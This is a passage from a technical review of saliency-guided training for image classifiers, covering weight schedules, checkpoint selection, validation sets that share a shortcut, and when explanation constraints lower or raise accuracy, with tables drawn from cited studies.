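A schedule can change the mask as well as λ. *Doctor-in-the-Loop* (Caragliano, Ruffini and colleagues, 2025) does this for CT scans of lung cancer patients. The network predicts whether treatment before surgery will leave at most 10% of the tumour cells alive. The first stage trains it on the whole image with λ = 0 until the validation loss stops improving. The second stage sets λ to 1 and uses a mask of the lungs as the target. The third stage shrinks the target to the tumour and a margin around it. The explanation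 loss is the mean squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and the current mask.

The paper compares this sequence with two alternatives. In one, a separate network trains on each mask, with λ = 1 from the start. In the other, a single network trains only on classification, in three steps, while the program blanks out the input outside the lungs and later outside the tumour region. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random patient who responds above one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

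| Training | AUC after whole image | AUC with lung mask | AUC with tumour mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence, with explanation loss | 52.8% | 60.1% | 62.9% |
| Separate networks, with explanation loss | 52.8% | 47.4% | 48.0% |
| Steps in sequence, narrowing the input | 52.8% | 39.6% | 48.4% |

The middle column comes closest to testing warm-up directly. Both guided networks use the lung mask at λ = 1, but only the first has already learned to classify, and it scores 12.7 points higher. It has also had more training, since each step can last up to 300 epochs and the separate network gets only one step. The third row suggests that additional steps alone don't produce the gain, although blanking out parts of the image also removes information.

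The benefit of narrowing the mask is harder to isolate because Caragliano and colleagues don't test a network that goes straight from the whole image to the tumour mask. Moving from the lungs to the tumour raised the AUC by 2.8 points and the explanation's overlap with the tumour (Dice coefficient) from 0.21 to 0.50. Narrowing the region further lowered performance, which they attribute to losing useful information around the tumour.

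All these results come from 64 patients, of whom 27% responded. The final network's accuracy was 73.3%, about what predicting that nobody responds would give. In the last column, the two AUCs for networks trained with an explanation loss have standard errors of 7.2 and 7.8 points. If these errors were independent, the 15-point difference between the AUCs would have a standard error of 10.6. The paper reports a highly significant difference between the two networks, but its test compares predicted probabilities, which can differ consistently even if both networks rank the patients equally well.

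### Raising the weight gradually

A sudden jump in λ can be disruptive when the classification gradient is small. In *Learning To Focus*, Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026) increase it gradually. They train medical image classifiers on classification alone for 5 epochs, raise λ from 0 to 0.1 over the next 5, and keep it there for the remaining 90. Their explanation loss for an image is the average saliency outside the mask minus the average inside. If the inside average is at least as high, the loss is set to zero and has no effect for that image, even at full λ.

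If the increase is linear, the average λ over the whole run is about 0.093, 7% below a constant 0.1, so the schedule can make a large difference only if the first 10 epochs have a lasting influence. Hossain and colleagues vary the final λ on one set of breast ultrasound images, but not how long the warm-up or the increase lasts. Accuracy was 87.76% with a final λ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and 85.71% with 0.3. These percentages fit a test set of 98 images, where the gap is two images.

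The closest test of gradually increasing a loss's weight comes from another field. *SynCo* (2026) trains a network to combine different kinds of input and uses an additional loss that depends on a randomly initialised layer. This loss acts on the wrong quantity early in training, as a saliency loss does, so its weight rises linearly from zero. The paper compares increases lasting 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 epochs, with five runs of each. The best length was 20 epochs, but results varied by only about two points. Starting at full weight (0 epochs) did little harm, though a saliency loss may behave differently.

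No published experiment appears to compare joint training, later fine-tuning and a gradual increase of λ for a saliency loss at equal compute. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. Hand-drawn masks and a known shortcut are reasons to apply the loss early, while learned masks are a reason to wait until a warm-up has made the classifier's predictions useful.

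Matching the number of epochs wouldn't make such a comparison fair. In timings by Zhang and colleagues, a penalty on input gradients made each training step take about 4.7 times as long. At that rate, 300 ordinary epochs followed by 50 guided ones take as long as 533 ordinary epochs, or about 115 guided ones. A joint run with the same computing time would therefore make only a third as many passes over the images, but more than twice as many guided ones.

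## Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

A training run produces a new version of the network after every epoch, and someone has to choose which to keep. Programs usually save checkpoints and score each one on validation images. They can either finish all the planned epochs and pick the best checkpoint, or use early stopping, which ends the run once the score has failed to improve for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience. Many papers use "the validation loss" as the score, but in guided training that could mean the classification loss, the explanation loss or their weighted total.

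### Which validation loss?

Suppose a run produces these two checkpoints. The last three columns give the total validation loss at different weights.

| | Classification loss | Explanation loss | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Epoch 25 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

From epoch 10 to epoch 25, the classification loss rises by 0.06 and the explanation loss falls by 0.30. The total loss, which weights the explanation loss by λ, is therefore lower at epoch 10 when λ = 0.1 and lower at epoch 25 when λ = 1. The two epochs tie at λ = 0.2, because the weighted fall in explanation loss is then 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

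With early stopping, the choice of which loss to monitor also determines whether the run reaches epoch 25. If the program monitors the classification loss with a patience of 10 and no later epoch improves on epoch 10, training ends at epoch 20.

Totals at different weights can't be compared. The same network, from epoch 10, has a total of 0.46 at λ = 0.1 and 1.00 at λ = 1. A search for the λ with the lowest total would therefore give a meaningless answer. With these two networks, the lowest total is 0.40 at λ = 0, 0.46 at λ = 0.1 and 0.76 at λ = 1, so the search would select λ = 0, which means no guidance.

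Writing the energy loss as a negative number, as Rao and colleagues do, reverses the result. The explanation losses become −0.40 and −0.70, and the lowest total falls from 0.40 at λ = 0 to −0.24 at λ = 1, so the search would choose the largest λ available. Tuning λ requires a score that doesn't contain λ, such as accuracy, the energy score or a combination of the two.

The same problem arises within a single run if λ changes. Suppose epoch 10 is the end of a warm-up with λ at 0, so its total is just the classification loss of 0.40. If λ is 1 from then on, the total at epoch 25 is 0.76, and the program keeps the unguided checkpoint from epoch 10. Scoring every epoch with the final λ, including those in the warm-up, avoids this.

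When the mask changes during training, even the explanation loss can't be compared reliably between checkpoints. When Caragliano and colleagues shrink the target from the lungs to the tumour, the same saliency map can have a higher loss. In ALIGN, the second network updates the masks throughout training, so a rise in explanation loss may come from a new mask rather than a worse map.

### Ranking checkpoints and ending the run

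Even when only classification is monitored, the checkpoint can be selected by validation loss or by validation accuracy. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much this choice matters for classifiers trained without a saliency loss. They trained ResNet-50 on two datasets of small photographs and compared each selected checkpoint's test accuracy with the best test accuracy at any epoch of the same run. When they trained with cross-entropy for the full number of epochs and selected by validation cross-entropy, the worst 5% of runs lost more than 18% of the best accuracy. Selecting by validation accuracy reduced that figure to 1.8%.

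Cross-entropy can be misleading because a few images can dominate it. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.1 to 0.001 on one image out of 100, the average loss rises by 0.046, but accuracy stays the same because the image was already misclassified. One or two such images could account for the whole rise in classification loss between epochs 10 and 25 in the example.

Accuracy and F1 are less reliable for deciding when to stop. Apicella and colleagues also tested small networks on 26 tabular datasets, using macro-averaged F1. The worst 5% of runs lost more than 17% of the best F1 score when they used F1 only to choose among the checkpoints of completed runs, and more than 43% when they also used it to stop training, with a patience of 20. The loss was probably larger with early stopping because such scores change in steps and the stopping rule doesn't count a tie as an improvement,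 so a long plateau ends the run.

Plateaus are a particular concern in guided training because the map may keep improving while accuracy stays flat. Finishing the run and then choosing a checkpoint takes more computation, but it preserves the later checkpoints. Apicella and colleagues tested only one criterion at a time, so how best to combine accuracy and alignment in a stopping rule is still an open question.

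### Selection rules in guided training

The simplest rule is to keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, as Faruqui and Dubey did in their October study of chest X-rays. Once validation accuracy had levelled off, a few images could determine which epoch's checkpoint they kept, since each of the 1,500 validation images accounts for only 0.07 percentage points. The explanation maps may differ much more across those epochs than the accuracies do.

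Other papers don't make clear how they choose a checkpoint. Hong and colleagues use early stopping to prevent overfitting in ALIGN, which has two networks with many loss terms, but they don't say what quantity they monitor. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), which compares methods for reducing shortcut learning, selects the best network in each of five data splits by "the validation loss", without specifying its terms. Plotting the loss terms separately, as Faruqui and Dubey did for training in their May study, would help.

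Checkpoints can also be selected on explanations alone. *Rational Multi-Modal Transformers for TCR-pMHC Prediction* (2025) does this for networks that predict which immune-cell receptors bind to which protein fragments. From epoch 350 of 500, the checkpoints with the best explanations generalised better than those with the lowest training loss. However, training loss is a weak baseline because it tends to favour overfitted networks. The inputs were also not images. In guided image classification, selecting on explanation loss alone can fail completely, because a network that ignores its input gets a perfect score under a gradient penalty.

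For each combination of saliency method, network layer and explanation loss, Rao and colleagues train at three values of λ and score every epoch on F1, energy score and intersection-over-union. That gives 150 candidate checkpoints on PASCAL VOC and 30 on MS COCO. Rather than choosing one, they keep every checkpoint on the Pareto front for these three measures and evaluate them all on the test images.

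This makes it possible to compare explanation losses without first deciding how much accuracy to give up. If one loss has the better front throughout, it is the better choice however the plotted measures are weighted. The energy loss had the best front for F1 and the energy score, while the L1 loss usually had the best front for F1 and intersection-over-union. The ranking of the losses therefore still depends on how alignment is measured.

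To show example maps, Rao and colleagues pick one network from each front with the rule mentioned earlier: the highest energy score at an F1 drop of at most 5 points. Here is how it would work on five invented checkpoints, if the unguided network has an F1 score of 80%:

| Checkpoint | λ | Epoch | F1 | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0005 | 12 | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 0.001 | 30 | 78% | 0.58 |
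| C | 0.001 | 45 | 77% | 0.57 |
| D | 0.005 | 20 | 76% | 0.66 |
| E | 0.005 | 45 | 73% | 0.72 |

C is not on the Pareto front because B is better on both measures. E loses 7 points, which is more than the allowance, so the rule selects D. It would select B with an allowance of 3 points and E with an allowance of 7. The allowance sets the trade-off between accuracy and explanation alignment, as λ does in training.

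The rule tends to select networks close to the 5-point limit, since alignment usually improves as F1 falls. Some of these will have met the limit only because their validation score was high by chance, so their F1 can drop by more than 5 points on new images. A second held-out set would give a fairer estimate of the selected network's drop in F1.

### Validation images that share the shortcut

All of these rules depend on what the validation images look like. If researchers split one collection at random, the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. Suppose 95% of the birds in both sets appear on their usual background, as in the original Waterbirds training data, and two checkpoints have these accuracies:

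| Checkpoint | Usual background | Unusual background | Validation set like the training set | Balanced validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the background | 99% | 40% | 96.05% | 69.5% |
| Relies on the bird | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The checkpoint that relies on the background scores slightly higher on validation images that resemble the training set, but more than 26 points lower on a balanced set.

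Scoring checkpoints by their accuracy on the rarest combination would help, but it requires background labels and enough images of that combination. If 1,000 validation images had the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, only about 12 would show waterbirds on land. If a network classifies 60% of such images correctly, its accuracy measured on 12 of them has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

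Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting classifiers that rely on shortcuts, using small datasets and deliberately keeping a strong shortcut in the validation images. So few validation images lacked the shortcut that choosing models and settings became unreliable. They argue that earlier studies often made this choice too easy by validating on plenty of such images, and so overestimated how well the methods work in practice.

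But validation images that match the shifted test set contain information that the method is supposed to do without. In the earlier linear example, the best λ depended on q, the share of future cases in which the background's link to the label reverses. A validation set with half its cases reversed shows that q is one half, and validation error is lowest when the model ignores the background entirely.

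*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) measured the effect for systems that answer questions about pictures. It compared selecting checkpoints on the shifted test set, on separate validation data with the same kind of shift, and on validation data like the training set. Selecting on the test set always gave the best results on shifted data. The shifted validation set came close, and the ordinary one did worse. One training method, SSL, beat the network it builds on only when the researchers selected checkpoints on shifted data, so the choice of validation set can determine whether a method appears to work.

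Rao and colleagues faced this problem with their version of Waterbirds. The published validation set was balanced like the test set, so using it would have leaked information about the test set. They rebuilt the validation set to contain only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, like their training set, then kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on it.

This makes the test of guidance stricter. A classifier that used only the background could get every validation image right, so any improvement on unusual backgrounds has to come from training rather than checkpoint selection. For the same reason, the choice among 350 epochs is nearly arbitrary with respect to those backgrounds. In one configuration, accuracy on landbirds over water had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across four runs. The choice of epoch may have contributed to that variation, along with differences in the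 random seed and in which images had masks.

Someone who has a few images from the setting where the classifier will operate can reasonably use them to choose a checkpoint. A fair comparison should then give competing methods the same images. Deep Feature Reweighting, one of the five methods that Delzer and Bender test, retrains only the final layer on a small balanced set. If it does as well as guided training when both use the same images, the masks may not be worth collecting.

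Without such images, masks on the validation set can provide information that the labels don't. In the example with two checkpoints, suppose the one that relies on the bird also has the higher energy score. Its accuracy is only 3 points lower, so the 5-point rule, applied to accuracy, would select it even if every validation bird appeared on its usual background. If relying on the background added 10 points to validation accuracy, the rule would reject the checkpoint that relies on the bird.

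This approach also assumes that better maps go with better generalisation. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found that methods that use masks during training improved accuracy under a distribution shift. But networks whose maps moved further towards the regions marked by experts did not reliably generalise better. The checkpoint with the highest energy score may therefore not perform best on shifted images.

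## Where explanation constraints cost accuracy

As in the linear example, a network that stops using the background gives up useful information when the test images resemble the training images.

### Why fewer features can't help an ideal predictor

A predictor that receives the whole image can ignore everything outside the object, so it can do anything that a predictor restricted to the object can do. Hong and colleagues prove a version of this in their paper on ALIGN, comparing an ideal predictor that uses all of an object's features with one that uses only some. The same proof works for comparing the whole image with the object alone.

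Let y be the label, coded as 0 or 1, x all the features of the image, and s the features that the restricted predictor may use. Under squared error, the best prediction from s is the average label among images with that s, and the remaining error is the variance of y around that average. The law of total variance splits this error in two:

average of Var(y | s) = average of Var(y | x) + average of Var( E[y | x] | s )

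The left side is the error of the restricted predictor, and the first term on the right is the error of the unrestricted one. The last term is the variance of the unrestricted prediction, E[y | x], among images with the same s. This variance can't be negative, so the restricted predictor's error is at least as high as the unrestricted one's. The two errors are equal only if the excluded features never change the best prediction. Hong and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, with entropy in place of variance.

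Suppose half the pictures in a dataset show a bird clearly enough to identify it with certainty, and in the other half the bird is too blurred to give any information. The two labels are equally common, and 95% of both clear and blurred birds appear on their usual background. A predictor that uses only the bird has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 and labels 75% of the pictures correctly. One that also uses the background has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.024 and labels 97.5% correctly. The background would not improve accuracy if every bird were clear.

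An ideal predictor uses the exact probabilities, but a trained network has to estimate them from a limited number of images. Each extra feature gives it another way to fit the training labels by coincidence. In the version of the linear example with correlated features, the ideal error was 0.48 with the background and 0.51 without it. Now suppose the background consists of 50 separate features, all normally distributed, and a least-squares model has to estimate a coefficient for each. With 200 training images, the expected error on new images is about 0.65 with the background and 0.51 without it. With 10,000 images, the errors are 0.48 and 0.51. Including the background lowers the expected error once there are more than about 850 training images.

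Guidance can therefore raise accuracy on similar test images without contradicting the proof, especially when training images are scarce. The loss in accuracy can also be smaller than the proof suggests, because a penalty on the saliency map doesn't completely prevent the network from using the background.

### Alignment and F1 on ordinary photographs

Rao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on ordinary photographs. They used PASCAL VOC, which has about 2,500 training photographs and 20 classes, and MS COCO, which has about 74,000 training photographs and 80 classes. On both datasets, better alignment generally came with a lower F1 score.

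They say accuracy falls because guidance discourages the network from using context, which makes classification harder, and because any shortcuts in the training photographs also work on the test photographs. In one of their examples, an unguided network treats a person as evidence for a bicycle. This is a mistake about what a bicycle looks like, but it helps on test photographs where people and bicycles still appear together.

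The cost also depended on the network. Rao and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 and two variants. In an X-DNN, a program can compute integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient-based explanation, in a single backward pass. The structure of a B-cos network lets a program calculate each pixel's contribution to the output directly. These are results for networks with high energy scores, guided through maps at the input layer:

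| Network | Energy score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 55.8% | 69.0% |
| X-DNN | 62.3% | 68.9% |
| B-cos | 71.7% | 79.4% |

Each network's loss is the drop from its own unguided F1, so the ten-point gap between the first and last rows doesn't measure it directly. Rao and colleagues report that the B-cos network lost much less F1 than the other two while improving its map. All three networks had the same photographs and boxes, so differences in the usefulness of context can't explain this. The other two networks' input-level maps are noisy, which Rao and colleagues suggest makes them hard to optimise.

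Some networks improved in both explanation alignment and F1. One X-DNN gained 7.2 points in energy score and 1.4 in F1, and another gained 11.9 points in intersection-over-union and 1.4 in F1. These are favourable results from the Pareto fronts, so the F1 gains could come from selection. They could also come from the extra training that guided networks received.

Large gains in alignment can also come with few annotations and little loss of accuracy. With boxes for only 25 of the PASCAL VOC photographs, guidance raised the energy score by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3.

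### What a reproduction confirmed

Sauter and colleagues repeated part of the study on MS COCO, with a single run for each setting.

| Claim by Rao and colleagues | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|
| The energy loss gives the best balance of energy score and F1 | Held |
| The L1 loss gives the best balance of intersection-over-union and F1 | Not reproduced, because the original thresholds were unavailable |
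| Within a box, the energy loss concentrates saliency on the object | Held |
| B-cos networks have the best maps and improve the most | Held |
| Guidance at the final layer improves the maps of all networks | Held for the energy and L1 losses, but not for RRR* |
| Guidance can improve F1 as well as alignment | Held for B-cos networks only |
| A few annotated images are enough to improve alignment | Held, with gains of a different size |
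| The energy loss tolerates boxes that are too large | Held |

The general trade-off between alignment and F1 appeared again. With RRR*, some networks had worse maps than the unguided network, and others had better maps but lower F1.

The exceptions to the trade-off were less consistent between the two studies. Rao and colleagues found networks that gained on both measures among the standard networks and X-DNNs, while Sauter and colleagues found them mainly among the B-cos networks. The reproduction used single runs and only one of the two original collections, so it can't show which kind of network benefits. Still, the different results make it risky to expect an F1 gain from an architecture just because one study found it.

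### When people need the context

Sauter and colleagues also questioned whether a classifier should ignore context at all. In a survey with 110 responses, they asked people whether each of six pictures showed a real car or a toy car. Participants first saw only the part of the picture inside the bounding box, then the whole picture.

Participants changed their answer 99 times after seeing the whole picture, and 80% of these changes were from wrong to right. They named the object alone as the main basis for their decision only 24% of the time. A toy car can look just like a real one in close-up, and its size is obvious only when something else is in view. In such cases, the background is evidence for the label, and a constraint that removes it can make the classifier less accurate even if the mask is perfect.

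The researchers picked the six pictures because they expected context to matter in them, so the survey can't be used to estimate how often it does. Participants also had a second chance to think about each car. A control group that saw the cropped picture twice would have separated the effect of context from the effect of looking again. The test was more severe than guided training, since cropping removes the surroundings altogether.

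### When the mask marks the wrong region

Accuracy can also fall because the mask is wrong. If a faulty mask marked the bottom row of the earlier waterbird map instead of the bird, the share of saliency outside the mask would be 0.67, and training could lower that share by moving saliency from the bird to the water.

Hong and colleagues tested different sources of masks on VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and on Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from four locations. They trained one version of ALIGN without the loss that compares map and mask. A second took its masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines regions in any picture. A third used the brightness of each pixel as the mask, and the full method learned its masks during training. These are the accuracies in per cent:

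| Test photographs | No mask loss | SAM masks | Brightness masks | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 |
| Location 46 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 |
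| Location 100 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 |

In the paper's table, SAM masks lowered accuracy relative to no mask loss on all four VLCS collections and at two of the four wildlife locations. Brightness masks lowered it in four of the eight rows. These results don't support the paper's text, which describes both kinds of mask as an improvement.

Brightness has little to do with whether a picture shows a car or a dog, yet brightness masks did better than SAM masks on all four VLCS collections and at two of the wildlife locations. This may be because a brightness mask rarely excludes an object completely, whereas a hard outline of the wrong region does. On VOC2007, brightness masks raised accuracy by 1.29 points, almost exactly as much as the learned masks did. An accuracy gain from an explanation loss is therefore weak evidence that its masks mark the right regions.

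Some of these differences are small. The drop of 2.65 points on LabelMe with SAM masks amounts to about 14 pictures, assuming a test set of about 530, which fits percentages elsewhere in the paper. The version without the mask loss keeps ALIGN's other constraints on the maps, so it isn't an ordinary classifier. Its results are identical to those the paper lists for DRE, an earlier method for stabilising explanations. The version with SAM masks was less accurate than the ordinary classifier on only three of the eight sets of photographs.

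A separate test gives more direct evidence that the SAM masks left out useful parts of the pictures. Hong and colleagues tested trained classifiers on pictures with everything outside the mask obscured. Compared with its accuracy on the unaltered pictures, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell about five points with SAM masks, to 80.00% on VOC2007 and 75.09% on LabelMe, and rose slightly with the learned masks, to 85.92% and 81.13%. But the second network had learned its masks by keeping whatever helped a classifier, which could include useful background.

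SAM has no information about the label the classifier has to predict. In one picture of dogs, it mainly outlined the surroundings, and some of its other masks were fragmented or nearly empty. With a nearly empty mask, almost all saliency counts as misplaced, including saliency on the object.

The learned masks also reduced accuracy in two rows, most clearly at location 43. Hong and colleagues suggest that masks sometimes leave out relevant features, and cite their proof about restricted predictors. The proof shows that leaving out features can reduce accuracy, but not that it did so here. At location 43, all six alternatives to the ordinary classifier were less accurate, including two that don't use saliency maps, so the cause may be something about these photographs rather than the masks.

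### When the constraint smooths too much

Some explanation losses constrain the shape of the saliency as well as its location. The L1 loss, for example, favours saliency that fills the mask evenly, so it penalises a network for recognising a bird by its beak alone and rewards it for using background inside the bounding box.

Rao and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate boxes by enlarging the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. Results became markedly worse with the L1 loss but hardly changed with the energy loss. In the reproduction, enlarging the boxes by 25% was enough to bring networks trained with the L1 loss below the unguided network on both F1 and energy score. A small error in the mask therefore does more harm if the loss also encourages even saliency.

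In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) built smoothing into the network instead of using an explanation loss. After an early layer, a filter blends each cell of a feature map with its neighbours, and the network adds a learned mixture of the blurred maps to the originals. They combined the filter with adversarial training, which uses images with small changes likely to cause mistakes.

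On ImageNette, a collection of photographs, the filter lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 66.6%. On CIFAR-10 and a set of small clothing pictures, accuracy rose by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Blurring may have caused the drop on ImageNette by removing fine detail, as when a striped pattern of 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes nearly uniform, but this is uncertain because the network also passes on the original feature maps. Adversarial training reduced accuracy much more than the filter did, since the same network reached 96.3% with ordinary training.

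### When the weight is too high

The constraint can also be too strong for the network, even if the mask is correct and the loss allows uneven saliency. In the chest X-ray sweeps, classification performance changed little over most of the range of λ, but in the few-shot brain scans, a high λ reduced accuracy by more than 20 points.

Modifying an explanation loss can change its effective weight unnoticed. Sauter and colleagues, for example, divide the energy score by the square root of the number of pixels in the boxes, because large boxes tend to have higher scores. On PASCAL VOC, this gave a higher F1 and a lower energy score than the ordinary energy loss, with λ = 0.5 for both. But for a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the division makes the gradient 100 times smaller, so λ = 0.5 has the effect of λ = 0.005. Lowering λ in the ordinary loss should also raise F1 and lower the energy score, so the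 higher F1 may have little to do with correcting for box size.

The same constraint can also have very different costs in different networks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, compared several methods on ImageNet-S, a collection with 919 categories and detailed object masks. They tested a ViT, a ResNet-101 and CLIP, a network that had first learned to match pictures with text. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent:

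| Training | ViT | CLIP | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 79.05 | 79.05 | 70.30 |
| Penalty on saliency outside the mask | 70.07 | 79.05 | 72.65 |
| L1 difference between map and mask | 70.78 | 79.25 | 72.74 |
| Their own method | 79.44 | 79.84 | 73.14 |

The two middle rows use Grad-CAM for ResNet-101 and a similar method for the other networks. Training with either loss lowered the ViT's accuracy by more than eight points, although its maps improved, passing a pointing-game test on about 91% of pictures, up from 87%. Missing context probably doesn't explain the drop, because ResNet-101 gained more than two points with the same pictures and masks.

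The size of the ViT's drop in accuracy depends heavily on the baseline, however. In the paper's February 2026 version, the unguided ViT reached only 67.13%, while the two guided ones reached 69.52% and 69.69%, so both guidance losses appeared to help. In the current version, the unguided result is 12 points higher, but the guided ones are only about one point higher. The opposite happened with ResNet-101 on the paper's other collection, where the unguided accuracy fell from 55.0% to 41.2% and the guided results stayed at about 55%, turning a near tie into a gain of 14 points. Such large changes suggest that differences in how the networks were trained could account for much of the apparent drop or gain in accuracy. The standard deviations across runs, at most 1.2 points for the first three ViT rows, don't capture this uncertainty.

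Chen and colleagues' own method applies the constraint less often, at every tenth training step, and only to pictures that the network already labels correctly with a probability above 0.75. It penalises influential regions that lie mostly outside the mask. In the current version, this method doesn't reduce accuracy in any of the three networks. But it also finds the influential regions in a different way, so the comparison doesn't establish that the lighter constraint protects accuracy.

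### Telling the causes apart

Training a classifier on pictures with everything outside the mask blanked out can help estimate how much accuracy depends on the context. In the linear example, no value of λ reduced accuracy more than ignoring the background entirely did. If a guided network does clearly worse than this classifier, with the same architecture and equally careful training, the loss of context probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

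Blanking out the background with a faulty mask also removes parts of the object, so this comparison can't show whether missing context or bad masks lowered accuracy. Correcting the masks on a sample of images and retraining at the same λ would distinguish the two. If accuracy recovers, the bad masks caused the drop.

A researcher could test for excessive smoothing by keeping the masks and replacing the L1 loss with the energy loss. To compare the losses fairly, they would need to sweep λ separately for each one and compare accuracy at similar alignment.

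Lowering λ is the easiest test but the hardest to interpret, because weakening the constraint tends to reduce every kind of accuracy loss it causes. The clearest sign that λ was too high is that accuracy recovers at a lower value while alignment barely changes.

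## Where explanation constraints raise accuracy

Discouraging a network from using the background can raise accuracy when the background stops predicting the label. Most reported gains come from tests with such a distribution shift, and others come from training with few images.

### When giving up a shortcut pays

In the earlier two-feature example, ignoring the background gave the lowest error once its link to the label had reversed. But guidance can pay off even if the link breaks for only some images. Suppose it costs c percentage points of accuracy on images with the usual background and gains g points on images with an unusual one. If a share q of the test images have an unusual background, guidance raises overall accuracy when

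q × g > (1 − q) × c, or q > c / (c + g)

In the earlier comparison of two checkpoints, the one that relied on the bird was 3 points less accurate on usual backgrounds and 56 points more accurate on unusual ones. That checkpoint is more accurate overall when more than 3/59, or about 5%, of the test images have unusual backgrounds.

Hong and colleagues look for a general guarantee in their paper on ALIGN, the method that learns its own masks. They compare two images with the same object and different backgrounds. If the probability of the correct label differs by at most ε between them and never falls below m, the cross-entropy differs by at most ε/m. For ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the limit is 0.1. A classifier that ignores the background has a small ε, so changing the background can't raise its loss much.

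Their matching result for squared error is wrong as printed. It limits the change in error to four times the change in the average output, provided the mix of labels stays the same. A counterexample is a classifier that uses only the background, in a dataset where half the birds are waterbirds. If every background switches at test time, the average output stays at 0.5, so the limit is zero, but the squared error rises from 0 to 1. Comparing the outputs image by image, as in the cross-entropy result, fixes this. Even then, the guarantee covers only the change in error, which is zero for a network that gives every image the same output.

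### Waterbirds with boxes on 1% of the images

Rao and colleagues tested guidance on Waterbirds-100, where every training bird appears on its usual background. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often over land and water. Guided networks had boxes for a random 1% of the training images and a λ of 0.05. These are the accuracies in per cent with the energy loss, averaged over four runs for guided networks and two for unguided ones:

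| Network | Guidance | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| B-cos | Input layer | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| B-cos | Final layer | 53.1 | 41.0 | 71.1 |
| X-DNN | None | 38.6 | 39.8 | 69.1 |
| X-DNN | Input layer | 49.2 | 47.0 | 73.1 |
| X-DNN | Final layer | 54.2 | 42.5 | 71.9 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | None | 53.7 | 39.6 | 70.8 |
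| Standard ResNet-50 | Input layer | 47.9 | 42.4 | 71.2 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Final layer | 60.7 | 56.1 | 78.1 |

Guiding the B-cos network at the input layer raised its accuracy on waterbirds over land by 12.7 points, but its overall accuracy by only 2.5 points. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of about 78% landbirds, in which waterbirds over land would make up only about 11% of the images. Accuracy on usual backgrounds barely changed, going from 99.4% to 99.2% for landbirds and from 96.5% to 96.6% for waterbirds.

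Rao and colleagues call waterbirds on land the worst group, but accuracy is lower for landbirds on water in every row of their table except the unguided X-DNN. Guidance weakened the B-cos network's shortcut but did not remove it. The network's accuracy on landbirds on water rose by only 3.2 points, and it still misclassified more than half of them.

The standard ResNet-50 is the exception. Guidance at the input layer lowered its accuracy on waterbirds over land from 53.7% to 47.9%, while accuracy on landbirds over water rose slightly. Both changes would occur if the network had become more likely to predict "landbird" regardless of the image. Guidance at the final layer gave this network the best results in the table, so the boxes weren't the problem. Its input-level maps are noisy, and a λ of 0.05 may also suit one layer better than the other.

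In a second test, the networks had to name the background instead of the bird, and the mask was the region outside the box. Bird and background always match in training, so the two tasks have the same training images and equivalent labels, and differ only in their masks. An unguided network therefore gives the same answers in both tests. For waterbirds over land, the unguided B-cos network's accuracy is 43.4% when the right answer is the bird and 56.6% when it is "land".

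Guidance towards the background raised that figure to 62.8%, so the B-cos network treated 37.2% of these pictures as waterbird pictures, compared with 43.4% without guidance and 56.1% with guidance towards the bird. The two kinds of guidance pushed the network in opposite directions, which an extra loss term that merely stabilised training would not do, so the content of the masks must matter. The standard ResNet-50 again did badly with guidance at the input layer, and its overall accuracy at naming the background fell from 78.1% to 75.1%.

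### From one photo collection to another

Waterbirds changes only the background, whereas a new photo collection can also differ in its cameras, viewpoints and mix of classes. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on each of the four collections in VLCS and tested them on the other three without retraining. The table gives accuracy in per cent. As before, DRE appears to be ALIGN without the mask loss.

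| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary training | DRE | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | LabelMe | 59.43 | 51.71 | 56.89 |
| VOC2007 | Caltech101 | 98.31 | 99.52 | 99.53 |
| VOC2007 | SUN09 | 73.02 | 73.74 | 74.03 |
| LabelMe | VOC2007 | 67.27 | 58.53 | 73.63 |
| LabelMe | Caltech101 | 90.04 | 89.59 | 96.63 |
| LabelMe | SUN09 | 56.36 | 51.35 | 61.36 |
| Caltech101 | VOC2007 | 51.68 | 53.11 | 49.60 |
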